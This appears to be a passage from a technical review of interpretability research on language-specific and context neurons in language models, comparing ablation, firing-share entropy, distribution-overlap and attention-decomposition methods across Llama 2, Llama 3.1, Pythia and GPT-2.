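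Neuron 669 reached an F1 of 0.90 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10%. After about checkpoint 30, the model's predictions of the sequences hardly improved, but they depended more and more on the neuron. The researchers call this a second-order circuit because it connects two parts that had already formed separately. They don't know why it forms, and the link to interference remains a guess.

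At some point in training, 229 neurons had an F1 of at least 0.85 for detecting German. Most stopped detecting it this well between checkpoints 10 and 15. Ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the loss, so a high F1 was not reliable evidence that the model used a neuron. The sudden burst of learning at checkpoint 10 may partly reflect the training schedule, because it coincided with warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising.

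The many early German neurons show that a model can hold the same information in many places. In this small model, most of the copies disappeared and one neuron became important. If more copies survive in larger models, that would help explain why ablating a single French neuron has little effect, but Quirke and colleagues studied only one model size.

### Counting how often neurons fire

*Language-Specific Neurons* introduced language activation probability entropy, a method that uses the share of tokens on which a neuron fires instead of passage averages. The study measured these shares on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a neuron also had to fire on at least 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

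This minimum partly solves the French-noun problem. A neuron active only on nouns, which are 20% of French tokens, would fall below it, but one active on nouns, verbs and adjectives might still pass.

The study also tried the same procedure with average activations in place of firing shares, a rare direct test of how to aggregate neuron activations. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, zeroing the neurons chosen by firing share mostly harmed predictions in the target language, while zeroing those chosen by average activation also harmed other languages. For example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons chosen by average activation made predictions in Spanish worse. The comparison may be slightly unfair to averages, because they can be negative and the entropy formula needs positive shares.

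The effects were less selective when the model had to write answers. GPT-4 rated the answers of the 70-billion-parameter model from 1 to 10, after the researchers had set different groups of neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | French answers | Spanish answers | Vietnamese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
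| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50. Removing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score. Removing random neurons had little effect, so these neurons clearly matter, but many of them aren't specific to one language.

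Part of the reason is that the method can count the same neuron more than once. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the totals for the seven languages add up to about 34,500 but include only around 23,000 different neurons.

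The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses cut-offs from the lowest 1% to the lowest 5% of entropy scores. A simpler baseline in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selects every neuron that stays active throughout every sentence in a language, which gives large sets with a lot of overlap. For programming languages, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the entropy method with minimum firing shares of 53% and 55% in two models. A Go neuron that is inactive in comments could still pass if comments make up a small enough part of the files.

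### Language or script

The two approaches find language neurons in different places. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in the middle layers. The entropy method found about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers, but only about 100 per layer from layer 5 to layer 47. *Language-Specific Neurons* suggests that the early layers convert text from different languages into a shared form, and the late layers convert it back into words.

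The models and training data differ, but the methods may also be finding different things. A neuron in an early layer that is active on any Chinese character would have a high firing share in Chinese without combining evidence from the whole passage. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which the researchers attribute to shared characters. When they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. This suggests that at least some of the neurons track the writing system more than the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, a later study that uses the same method, makes a similar but more general claim in its title.

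Europarl's nine languages only partly control for this confound. Greek is the only one with its own alphabet, so a Greek neuron could simply respond to Greek letters. French shares most of its letters with the other seven, so script is a less likely explanation for the French neuron.

### Comparing whole distributions

The alternative to firing shares in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* rests on one formula. For languages A and B, the method calculates

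overlap = ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv

where p_A(v) and p_B(v) describe how often the neuron has activation v in each language. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method divides the languages into two groups so that the overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If it is small enough, the neuron counts as specific to the languages in the smaller group.

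How languages are grouped affects which neurons a search finds. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the neurons specific to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Changing 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese text. A search that compares Chinese with every other language, including Japanese, could miss these shared neurons, making it seem that the model has no important Chinese neurons. The same could happen with Spanish and Portuguese in Europarl.

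The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average in other languages. To test whether any change of that size would have the same effect, they shifted randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by equivalent amounts. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected single-language neurons. A group of neurons can therefore have a large effect in an eight-billion-parameter model, even though a single French neuron had almost no effect in a model of similar size. The two results come from different models and measurements, however, and because the researchers didn't ablate the neurons one by one, the study doesn't show whether they are redundant or each contribute part of the effect.

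Comparing distributions also finds English neurons that firing shares miss. *Language-Specific Neurons* found only 836 English neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer. But 63–72% of the English neurons found by comparing distributions have a negative average activation on English text. Changing the neurons found this way switched the model's output from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for the 61 English neurons found by firing share. Changing those 61 neurons was much better at switching the output into English.

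Firing shares work even less well on the final value of a neuron in a gated MLP. That value is positive on about half of all tokens in every language, so the shares are nearly equal. Its distribution still differs by language, but the method that compares distributions also becomes less selective there.

### Finding context neurons from attention weights

All these methods start with activations from labelled texts. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, instead starts with the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model to study how information about a whole passage could reach a neuron. The attention heads that join the pieces of a word mostly attend to nearby tokens. But six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their attention broadly over the preceding text, and how much they attend to each token depends only weakly on what the token is.

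For a fixed current token, a head's attention to the token x_i at position i is approximately

weight_i = p_i · k(x_i) / Σ_m p_m · k(x_m)

where p_i depends on position and k(x_i) on the token. The difficulty is the sum in the denominator, because it depends on every token in the text. In a head that spreads its attention broadly, this sum combines many small terms, so it tends to stay close to the same value. Gibson measures it on one "calibration text" and then treats it as a constant. The combined input from the six heads to neuron j becomes

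input_j ≈ Σ_i p_i · c_j(x_i)

Here c_j gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score, calculated from the weights. If four tokens each have a p of 0.25 and their scores are 3, 0, 3 and −2, the neuron's input is 1. The model itself computes this weighted average over the text, replacing the researcher's average over activations, and the neuron receives the result at a single token.

Gibson found more than a hundred neurons to which at least 20 vocabulary tokens make a large contribution, including neurons for astronomy, religion and code. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, although it wasn't active on the calibration text. Its highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "centre" and "behaviour", and its lowest include "color", "center" and "gotten".

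The same lists show a confound that would not be visible in a passage average. "BBC", "London" and "NHS" also score highly, and "Texas", "Seattle" and "baseball" score very low. The neuron may therefore respond to British subjects as well as British spelling, so an American article about London could partly activate it.

To test the approximation, Gibson compared it with the six heads' actual contributions on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation across neurons was 0.95. The approximation was less accurate on texts with an unusual number of common words such as "the". For a religion neuron, it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible.

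This test covers only part of each neuron's input. The current token and the other six heads also contribute, so a neuron with a high correlation may still be inactive at times when the six tested heads increase its input. Gibson also doesn't ablate the neurons, so it is unclear how much the model relies on them.

The method can't yet independently confirm the French or Go neurons. It applies only to the first layer, and in Pythia the first MLP layer receives no information from earlier tokens. Pythia also uses rotary positional encoding, under which the relative attention a head gives two tokens can change with their positions, so the separation into p_i and k(x_i) no longer holds.
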